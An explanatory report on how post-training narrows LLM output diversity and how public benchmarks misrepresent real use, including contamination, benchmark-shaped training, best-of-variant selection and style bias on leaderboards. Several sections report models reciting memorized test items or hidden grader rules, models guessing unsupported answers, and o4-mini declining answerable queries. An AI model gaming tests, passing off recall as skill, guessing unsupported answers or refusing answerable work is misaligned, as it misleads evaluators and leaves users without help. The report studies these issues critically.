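| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Training on the broader examples typically restored about 40% of the diversity that Think's demonstrations had removed. Think and Instruct then ended up with nearly the same diversity by different routes, so a study of only one of them could easily have attributed the loss to the wrong stage.

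Some of the lost variety didn't help users, because it came from the variety of mistakes that models made before training removed them. When Karouzos and colleagues compared correct answers alone, only 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced a cliché in one open model's fiction, a character named Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The chat format also contributes. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the markers that set out a conversation for the model significantly narrow what it writes.

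Narrowing isn't inevitable, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's output can be more varied than the texts it is meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset. Training on demonstrations could make the output more or less varied, whichever brings it closer to those texts.

### What users lose and gain

Some tasks require a model to be unpredictable. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four instruction-following versions of it. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the instruction-following models strongly favoured 7, as people do. The base model's choices were spread much more evenly, though it also picked 7 most often.

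They then had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. In a version of hide-and-seek, the program searched the spot where the model was most likely to hide. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
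|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, demonstrations only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, with preference optimization | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Models with higher scores on a popular public leaderboard tended to do worse at these tasks. The loss is easy to measure in games like hide-and-seek because they have a clear right answer (be random), though few people need a chatbot to play them.

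West and Potts asked a base model and two instruction-following models for four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, people compared pairs drawn from 15 poems, five per model, in separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. Base-model poems won all four originality contests, one of the four preference contests and none of the pleasantness contests. Across the poems, preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. A developer who trains on preferences like these will get pleasant poems. The contests were small and picked out each model's best poem, so they are weak evidence about its average one.

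Sameness can also carry over into what people write with a model's help. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT. Writers could press a key to see five suggested continuations, and they accepted one about 70% of the time with either model. Each model wrote roughly a third of the text in the essays written with it.

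The researchers reduced each essay to its key points and measured how much they overlapped with the key points of other essays on the same topic. The average score was 0.1536 for essays written alone, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. The extra similarity came from InstructGPT's text, while the writers' own sentences stayed as varied as before. The effect is modest, and the comparison doesn't isolate RLHF because the InstructGPT model was text-davinci-003, which came from a later line of models than the original GPT-3.

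The gains in quality can be large. Karouzos and colleagues had the Olmo models write 16 stories per prompt and counted the distinct ones, treating near-duplicates as one story. The base model produced about 6.9 distinct stories, while Think and Instruct produced about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred Think and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons. The judge compared stories in pairs, so it could not penalize a story for resembling the same model's other 15 attempts.

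Variety is also less useful when many of the responses are bad. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Shypula and others, who counted only high-quality outputs and found that models trained on preferences kept more diversity among them. For a person who wants one decent story, the instruction-following model is probably the better choice. Reduced variety is a problem for people who need many ideas and for readers who see what many users have produced. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help could raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike.

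### Do different models write the same things?

A user who is tired of one model's ideas can try another, but this helps only if the second model's ideas are different. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models. They reported detailed results for 25 of the models, with 50 responses from each model to each request. They measured how similar the responses were using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar content get similar lists, and a similarity of 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction.

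Responses from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues call this similarity an "Artificial Hivemind".

Two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary whoever writes them, so a similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it looks beside the 0.1 to 0.2 typical of responses to unrelated requests. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded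 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61.2% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. So there is more repetition than the shared question explains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so they might also give this answer often, but nobody has measured how often they would in the same test. The researchers tried a small pilot with paid online participants but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

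### Has the loss persisted in newer models?

Responses from the same model have probably become more alike since 2024. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared releases from 2024, 2025 and 2026 in five families of open models, with one release per family each year. They collected at least 30 responses per model to each of 279 requests and applied 25 measures of similarity in meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. For responses from the same model, 22 measures changed significantly between 2024 and 2026, 17 of them toward greater similarity.

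It is less clear whether different models are converging. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, used embeddings to examine three years of releases and found that diversity fell significantly over time. Qiu and colleagues also used embeddings and found that models had moved 10% closer together. But when they compared responses sentence by sentence, the distance between models had grown by 9.6%. Of the 21 measures that changed significantly between models, 14 showed them moving apart, especially in vocabulary and in how they open and close a response.

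The sentence-level result probably deserves more weight. In a test on 90 pairs of responses, people's ratings of similarity in meaning correlated at 0.61 with sentence-by-sentence matching and at 0.42 with whole-response embeddings. Embeddings also barely reflected differences in form that people noticed. A person who switches models may therefore get similar broad ideas in noticeably different words.

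These trends don't show that instruction training caused the change, since the newer models also differ in size, design and pretraining data. Qiu and colleagues used only small models, including OpenAI's and Google's lightweight ones, and warn that larger commercial systems may behave differently.

### Ways to restore variety

Raising the temperature often isn't enough to make a model's outputs varied. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts where every option should have been equally likely. More than 94% of calls produced the same option. On some prompts, the gap in log-odds between the most likely option and its rival exceeded 14, or odds of more than 1.2 million to one at temperature 1. Temperature divides that gap, so a gap of 14 still gives odds of about 1,100 to one at temperature 2.

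As the paper's title indicates, the same models can describe a distribution that they cannot sample from. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, uses this ability. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. A model that always gives the most typical answer will respond to a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but it will still produce some variety when asked for five, because the most typical list of five jokes is varied.

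Verbalized sampling raised measured diversity on creative writing tasks to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests. When the researchers directly asked one model three times for a story opening with "Without a goodbye," every story was about a woman named Elara who vanished, leaving a cold side of the bed. With verbalized sampling, the model wrote about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

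People also noticed more variety with verbalized sampling. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of jokes at 1.83 with direct requests and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. Asking for five jokes without probabilities reached 2.93, so asking for a list produced nearly all of the increase for jokes. For poems, the scores were 1.90 with direct requests, 2.07 with a list and 2.39 with verbalized sampling. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. A version that also asked the model to think step by step avoided the loss.

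Rewording a request can also help, though perhaps less than it appears to. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. Measured diversity rose, and the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses the researchers could classify. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, so some of the extra diversity may have been only in wording.

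Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot fix the collapse just by changing how a model is used, because it is built into the model's weights. They found that making the Think models answer without reasoning first did not restore diversity. That rules out one remedy, but they did not test prompts like Zhang and colleagues' verbalized sampling. On the Tulu model, verbalized sampling kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity after preference optimization, while direct requests kept about a quarter. The model evidently retained much of its variety, but users had to know how to ask for it.

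Developers can spare users that effort by changing the training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods. DivPO selects training examples to keep responses that are good but rare, and Chung and others give unusual answers more weight in the training objective. CRPO rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Spectrum Tuning trains on many valid outputs instead of one preferred answer. Developers still have to decide where they want variety, since someone who asks for a drug dose should get the same answer every time. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jain and others, which found that current methods cannot preserve diversity only where it is beneficial.

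## Do public tests ask for and reward what users want?

Public tests of language models concentrate on programming, mathematics and factual questions, while most people who use chatbots want advice, information or help with writing. OpenAI noticed a similar mismatch in 2022 when it compared public datasets with its customers' requests, and much larger studies of use have appeared since. Users also leave out information that test questions supply, and the usual marking schemes don't measure some things that matter to users, such as how much harm a wrong answer does.

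### What people ask for

The most detailed account of consumer use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to sort about 1.1 million messages sent to ChatGPT between May 2024 and June 2025. By the end of that period, practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas) made up about 29% of messages. Writing made up about 24%, as did looking up information. Over the whole period, programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, mathematical calculation for 3% and data analysis for 0.4%. Tutoring and teaching accounted for 10.2%, more than those three combined.

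In about two thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or summarise text they had supplied. A test that requires a new essay or story therefore covers the smaller part of the writing help people ask for.

OpenAI has since released newer figures that use the same classification prompts. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, found from these figures that the task mix had changed a lot in two years.

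| Kind of request | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

Looking up information now makes up about a fifth of messages. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, points out that this share rose less in these files than in the earlier data, so differences of a few points between the two releases don't mean much. The larger shifts matter for test design, because a benchmark that copied the 2024 mix exactly would now give writing far too much weight.

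People also raise more personal subjects than most exams cover. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* studied 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a panel of US volunteers and found that health was the most common of 28 subjects, at 10.2% of conversations.

Programming matters more than its small share of ChatGPT use suggests. OpenAI's figures leave out business accounts and its coding agent, Codex, and Chatterji and colleagues suspect that many programmers have moved to specialised tools. The mix of uses also varies between products. Coding was the top use of Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai, in February 2026, at 35%, according to the news site The Decoder. In the June edition of its usage report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Code and technical work made up about a sixth, explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. That count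 covers chat and Cowork, an office-work product, but not Anthropic's separate coding tool.

Even for one product, the task mix depends on whether we count conversations or tokens. Among work conversations, Anthropic found that building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. Counting tokens would therefore give each app roughly 15 times the weight of an explanation. So p_use(x) has no single correct value. A company that sells a coding agent has good reason to care about coding tests, but a general ranking of chatbots needs a broader mix.

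### Common uses that tests neglect

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, read the release notes of models from seven developers and listed 19 benchmarks in common use. Ten of the 19 test only programming or mathematics. In Chatterji and colleagues' sample, those subjects plus data analysis made up less than 8% of messages.

Miller and Tang then took the 100 most common work tasks from a dataset of four million Claude requests and identified by hand the skills each task needed. These 100 tasks accounted for just over half of all use. Tasks that involve reviewing work, meaning finding faults and suggesting improvements, made up 58.9% of that use, but Miller and Tang found no widely adopted benchmark for reviewing work. They also found none for restructuring data, such as converting references from one citation style to another, though this made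 up only 4.0%.

The 58.9% figure overstates the gap because one task could count towards several skills. For example, correcting errors in software counted as both technical assistance and reviewing work, and coding benchmarks cover some of it. No comparable benchmark covered a user pasting in an email and asking whether it sounds rude.

For some uses, the available test measures only part of the job. The closest matches Miller and Tang found for summarising were FACTS Grounding, which measures whether a response sticks to its source document, and MRCR, which measures whether a model can retrieve particular passages from a long artificial text. A model could do well on both and still write a summary that omits the one point its reader needed. This is a question of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Few of the benchmarks in Bean and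 colleagues' review of construct validity used complete real-world tasks, so most depend on an argument that skill at part of a task, or at an artificial version of it, carries over to the real one.

Creative requests show the same pattern. In *Societal Impacts Research Requires Benchmarks for Creative Composition Tasks*, Shen and Guestrin (2025) started from two million prompts in two public chat logs and analysed those that asked for something new within given constraints. These requests range from fan fiction to cover letters and have no single right answer. Earlier studies estimated that they make up 28% to 62% of use. Shen and Guestrin found that existing creativity tests mostly concern fiction, often at the standard of a professional writer. They found no evaluations for several everyday uses, including business ideas, academic writing and job applications. Broad benchmark collections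 such as HELM contain varied tasks, but the shortened version behind HELM's leaderboard relies on tasks with one reference answer.

The chat logs date from 2023 and 2024, and Shen and Guestrin analysed only English prompts. Public logs also lean towards casual use, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), so the high end of the 28–62% range probably doesn't apply to office workers. The gap has begun to close. Miller and Tang found a newer test, WritingBench, that covers persuasive, technical and informative writing across 100 subdomains, but they had to search beyond the benchmarks that developers commonly reported.

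### What real requests leave out

A test can cover the right kind of task but describe it differently from how users would. In the SWE-bench family of coding benchmarks, an agent receives a description of a problem from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and has to change the software so that it passes a set of automatic checks. The descriptions are often careful reports by people who know the project. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared 1,229 of these descriptions with 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding agents. They found that 88% of the real requests stated the problem and at most minor details such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. The tone also differed, with 87% of the real requests written casually and 94% of the benchmark descriptions written formally.

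To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort each description's sentences by the kind of information they gave. For a bug, the kinds were the observed failure, the desired behaviour, the steps that reproduce the failure, details of the computer set-up, and anything else. The researchers kept the problem statement, sometimes with the "anything else" category, in the same proportions as in real requests, and had GPT-5.4 reword the text in the style of real users. The code and the checks stayed the same. Seven models attempted 381 tasks three times in each version, with these average success rates:

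| Model | Original description | Realistic request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% (1st) | 45.9% (1st) |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% (2nd) | 43.5% (3rd) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% (3rd) | 41.6% (4th) |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% (4th) | 44.0% (2nd) |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% (5th) | 40.7% (5th) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% (6th) | 36.7% (6th) |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% (7th) | 30.1% (7th) |

Every model did worse, by an average of 6.4 points, or about 14% of the original success rate. The order changed only among models that were already close. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, and it cost 6.5 cents per task against 16.1 for Qwen3.7 Plus, so a buyer who trusted the original ranking could have paid more for a model that was no better. The evidence for that swap is weak, because the two models were at most a point apart in both versions, and their results varied by about that much from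 run to run. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant 3.7-point shift in the gap between them, but the averages in the table imply a shift of only 1.5 points.

Kim and colleagues then tested four of the models, removing one kind of information at a time. Casual wording alone had no significant effect. Removing the reproduction steps, set-up details and miscellaneous information lowered success on bug fixes by only 1.8 points in total. Removing the desired behaviour lowered it by another 8.0 points. For feature requests, the user's reason for wanting the feature was the most helpful extra detail, adding 3.4 points on average, though the effect was significant for only one model. Only 5% of real requests included such a reason.

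The benchmark may exaggerate how much users lose. Its agents got a single message and could not ask what the user wanted, as they could with a real user. The automatic checks also enforce the behaviour that the original project chose. If the request no longer mentions that behaviour, an agent can fail the checks with a sensible fix that the user would have accepted. The study did not include the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which might be better at guessing what a terse request means.

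### What companies add to requests

People may type very little into a company's chatbot, but the company usually adds extensive standing instructions. These can set the tone and length of responses, forbid certain subjects and specify when to hand over to a human. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), who work at the chatbot company Yellow.ai, tested how well models follow such instructions. They selected 600 queries from the company's internal benchmark. The models played five roles, including IT support agent and teachers' support agent, and received relevant passages from a knowledge base with each query. An AI judge counted the instructions each response broke.

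The paper says in one place that there are ten models, but its results cover 13 models or settings. Total violations ranged from 660 for GPT-5 to 1,330 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, or 1.1 to 2.2 per query. One response can break several instructions, so these totals don't show how many responses were faulty.

Models with almost the same accuracy could differ widely in how often they broke instructions. GPT-4.1 answered 87% of the queries correctly and GPT-4.1 mini 86%, but GPT-4.1 mini broke instructions 1,077 times and GPT-4.1 only 782 times. A test of accuracy alone would rate them as nearly equal, while a company that had to review the violations would have 38% more to review with the smaller model. The exact counts should be treated with some caution because the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models tested (it came third, with 731 violations). All the models also date from 2025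 or earlier.

### When a wrong answer is worse than none

Suppose a model does not know an answer but could guess correctly with probability p. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess earns p on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing is never worse, however small the chance of success. Now suppose that a right answer is worth 1 to a user and a wrong one costs c. The average value of the guess is

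p − c(1 − p)

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, while a user gains 1 point from a right answer and loses c points from a wrong one. If a model's guess has probability p of being right, then with p = 0.3 and c = 1 the guess earns an average of 0.3 points on the test, while the user loses an average of 0.4. The guess helps the user on average only if p is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c = 1 and 75% when c = 3.

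The penalty c for a wrong answer depends on the situation. Someone who wants ideas about why a car rattles can quickly discard bad ones. If c is 0.2, the same 30% guess is worth 0.16, and a model that refused to speculate would be annoying. For a question about a drug dose, c may be far above 3.

This incentive to guess can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models both know 60% of the answers on a test. One guesses at the rest and gets 30% of its guesses right, so it scores 72%. The other admits when it does not know and scores 60%. For a user to whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good (c = 1), the guesser is worth 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44 per question and the other model 0.60. Exact matching, which most benchmarks use for at least part of the score, favours the guesser unless the designers add a penalty for errors.

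Tripathi and colleagues recorded correct answers, unsupported ones and cases where the model declined to answer fully, so their results show how much this matters with real models. The last two columns below apply the formula to their figures, with each unsupported answer counted as wrong.

| Model | Correct | Unsupported | Declined | Value at c = 1 | Value at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87% | 7% | 5% | 80 | 66 |
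| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 4% | 9% | 82 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 82% | 3% | 15% | 79 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 81% | 8% | 11% | 73 | 57 |

GPT-4.1 has the most correct answers of these four models but falls to third when errors are penalized heavily. Letting Gemini reason before answering added only one point of accuracy but cut unsupported answers from 8% to 3%. Gaps of a point or two in the table could be due to chance, and the judge may have favored its own answers.

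Declining to answer also has a downside, but the formula doesn't penalize it. Tripathi and colleagues found that o4-mini declined 16% of the time, often when it had enough information to answer. A company that paid for such a model would still need a person to help the customers whose questions it declined.

The answer key can also be wrong. Miller and Tang cite an error rate of 6.49% for MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and 57% for its virology questions. Many models score close to 90%, so some of the marks they lose may be for correct answers.

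### Answers that people can check

A wrong answer does less harm if the user notices the mistake, and a model can help by citing a source, stating its assumptions or admitting uncertainty. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) examined whether tests reward this in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. Two trained coders scored 16 benchmarks, most of them influential in alignment research, giving each a 0, 1 or 2 on eight properties that affect how well a model works with people.

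None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether a response helps the user check it. Only τ-bench even partly measured whether users can steer how the model does a task. Four benchmarks measured some aspect of interaction, but mostly different ones, such as remembering facts about the user or repairing misunderstandings. Using real requests doesn't by itself make a benchmark measure interaction. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations but marks single responses against a checklist.

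It is unclear whether users want help with checking. In the Rutgers panel, people asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. Perhaps most of them did not care enough to check, but a person who believes a false answer also has no reason to ask for evidence, so these low rates do not show that the help would be useless. They do suggest that models will get little credit for it in tests based on users' votes.

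How much a model helps with checking also depends on the product it is used in. Vishwarupe and colleagues collected 180 conversations with three models under four sets of instructions, and coders rated each from 0 to 2 for how well it supported checking. Instructions that asked for such support raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all four sets. A benchmark that tested either model with one standard prompt would not have shown this difference.

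They make the same point with an imagined example from medicine. Two clinics use the same model, and a doctor at each asks about a drug interaction. One clinic's software passes the question directly to the model. The other clinic's software makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Any test of the model alone would give both clinics the same score.

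### What narrow tests are good for

No fixed test can match every user's needs, so criticizing a benchmark for not representing everybody is a bit unfair. Anthropic (2026) found in the March edition of its usage report that the ten most common tasks made up only 19% of use on Claude.ai, so a benchmark that covered all ten perfectly would still miss most of what people do there. How much an error matters can also change from one request to the next, even for the same person.

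Defenders of standard benchmarks add that every developer's model gets the same fixed questions, while results from a particular product are hard to compare with anyone else's. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that such tests are useful and often necessary for measuring what a model can do, but they object to using the scores as evidence about finished products. They also concede that their eight properties come largely from research on how people work with computers, and that a list drawn from another field would expose different gaps. The sample of sixteen benchmarks is also small, so a test of how well users can check answers may exist outside it.

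Narrow tests are particularly useful for diagnosis. In everyday use, the task, the wording and the codebase all change at once, so when a coding agent fails, the developer often can't tell why. Kim and colleagues held everything else fixed, so they could identify one cause of failure, which was that the request didn't state the desired behaviour. A perfectly representative sample of requests would have given a more realistic success rate but wouldn't have revealed this cause. An easy remedy may be for the agent to ask the user what the software should do instead before it starts on a bug.

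## How much do developers' efforts to score well inflate the scores?

Developers compete on benchmark scores, and some of their methods raise the score more than they improve the model. The test's questions may get into the training data. Developers may also train on tasks that resemble the test, try many versions of a model and publish only the best result, or give the model a style that graders like. Recent studies have measured effects from zero to about 17 points out of 100.

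### Test questions in the training data

Developers train base models on web text that includes many benchmark questions. Researchers call this contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways it happens. Automatic collection can pick up a benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Instruction-training datasets may contain similar questions with answers. A developer may also add test items on purpose. Removing exact copies doesn't fully solve the problem, because paraphrases remain.

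Memorizing test questions can reverse a ranking. *CoEval* (2026) trained a tiny model with half a billion parameters to memorize 200 public science questions. It outranked the much stronger GPT-4o mini on those questions, but not on new ones.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested four open base models for contamination by giving each one a few solved examples and a test question, then letting it keep writing after its answer. A base model will normally make up more questions in the same format. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base instead wrote the benchmark's next questions, in order and with the correct answers. In one programming problem it reproduced the benchmark's typo "examble". Counting only complete matches of question and answer, the researchers recovered 96% of the programming test HumanEval from this model, and 80% of the word problems in GSM8K.

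They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every recovered item wrong.

| Base model | Original average | With recovered items marked wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. But the last column shows the most the recovered items could have added, since a model may be able to solve some questions without relying on having memorized them. ERNIE's GSM8K score drops from 91 to 17 under this rule, though it could surely solve more than 17% of grade-school problems without memorization. On the other hand, the method misses anything a model has memorized but doesn't recite.

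Qin and colleagues also found signs of memorized tests in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open model. One task is to write a four-part harmony, and its instructions don't specify vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the task's hidden checks enforce. An AI judge found that in normal attempts at 63 tasks, the model stated hidden rules on nine, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

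### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, after engineers screened them for faults. Scores on it became a standard figure in announcements of new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

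The first was that many of the remaining failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the checks accepted only a particular implementation. One required a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the checks tested for features that the description left out.

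Those faulty problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best reported score had already reached 80.9%. (The research group Epoch AI had earlier judged the benchmark's error rate to be relatively low.)

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, it drew on the software's release notes in its reasoning to identify a parameter that the checks required but the description did not. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added about six points to GPT-5.2's score. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

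Bad checks lowered scores, while memory raised them. Memory helped most where the description was incomplete, so a late gain on this benchmark could easily reflect better recall. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same procedure found fewer and milder cases.

### Training on tasks shaped like the test

A developer can also prepare a model for a test by training it on new tasks with the same format and kind of grading, without using the test's own questions. Critics call this "benchmaxxing". Whether it inflates the score depends on how much of the improvement carries over to other work.

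In programming, much of the improvement from training seems to carry over to other tests. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on Python repair tasks. Its score rose from 47.4% to 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 25.0% to 38.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. On a second version of SWE-bench Pro, it gained 21.8 points overall and 21.5 on the Python problems alone, so it had learned more than how to handle one language. However, all these tests use the same general kind of task.

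Training for chat comparisons may carry over less to other tasks. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by the votes of its visitors, who also write the requests. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from the site. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from the site's requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests marked by an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show an equal gain in people's votes. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but access to the site's data could still be an advantage. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of that data.

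Weaker results elsewhere can also raise suspicion that a model was trained for the tests. The biology software company LatchBio reported in *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* that Kimi K3 scored close to the strongest models on coding but performed more like the older Claude Opus 4.6 on LatchBio's own biology tests. The model also kept referring to a "grader", even when there wasn't one. These references are better evidence of training for tests than the gap in scores, since a model can be better at coding than at biology.

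### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer can get a higher score just by measuring several times. Suppose n variants of a model are equally good, with true score θ, and random error in each measurement has standard error σ. The expected value of the best measured score is

θ + σ·E[ max(Z₁, …, Zₙ) ]

where each Z is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. The second term is the inflation:

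| Variants tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation, in standard errors | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

If the standard error is 10 points, a developer who tests ten variants and publishes the best result can expect to overstate its score by about 15 points.

Singh and colleagues found that LMArena let developers test variants privately and choose which to publish. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. To see how much this could raise a score, they entered the same model twice without telling LMArena. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

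LMArena replied that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from that noise. The intervals extended about 21 points on either side of each score. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of ten equally good variants would score about 17 points too high on average.

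The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, the gain is about 50 points from testing 20 variants according to the main text, but about 100 points from testing ten according to a summary box. LMArena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. According to the formula, that corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points, which is reasonable for so many votes. A model with an 11-point lead over an otherwise equal opponent would win about 51.6% of votes. That is enough to change its rank when scores are close, but it doesn't indicate a much better model.

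New votes also reduce the inflation that comes from luck. If a model collects as many votes after its release as before, and all votes count equally, half of that inflation remains. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best variant is good. When variants differ in quality, part of the gain is real. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059.

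Both sides have a stake in the dispute. LMArena runs the leaderboard, and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models. LMArena promised to label a model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in if the developer tested more than ten models in parallel before release.

### Writing in a style that voters like

People who vote on responses also react to how they look. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the leaderboard estimated this effect by adding style to the formula that turns votes into scores:

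log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ·z

Here β is a model's strength, z measures how the two responses differ in length and formatting, and γ is the effect of that difference on votes. The new β values estimate how the models would compare if their responses had the same style. Length mattered most, with a coefficient eight times that of any formatting feature. The correction changed some models' positions considerably.

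| Model | Original rank | Rank after style correction |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The correction may also remove some real quality. As LMSYS acknowledges, a response that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better.

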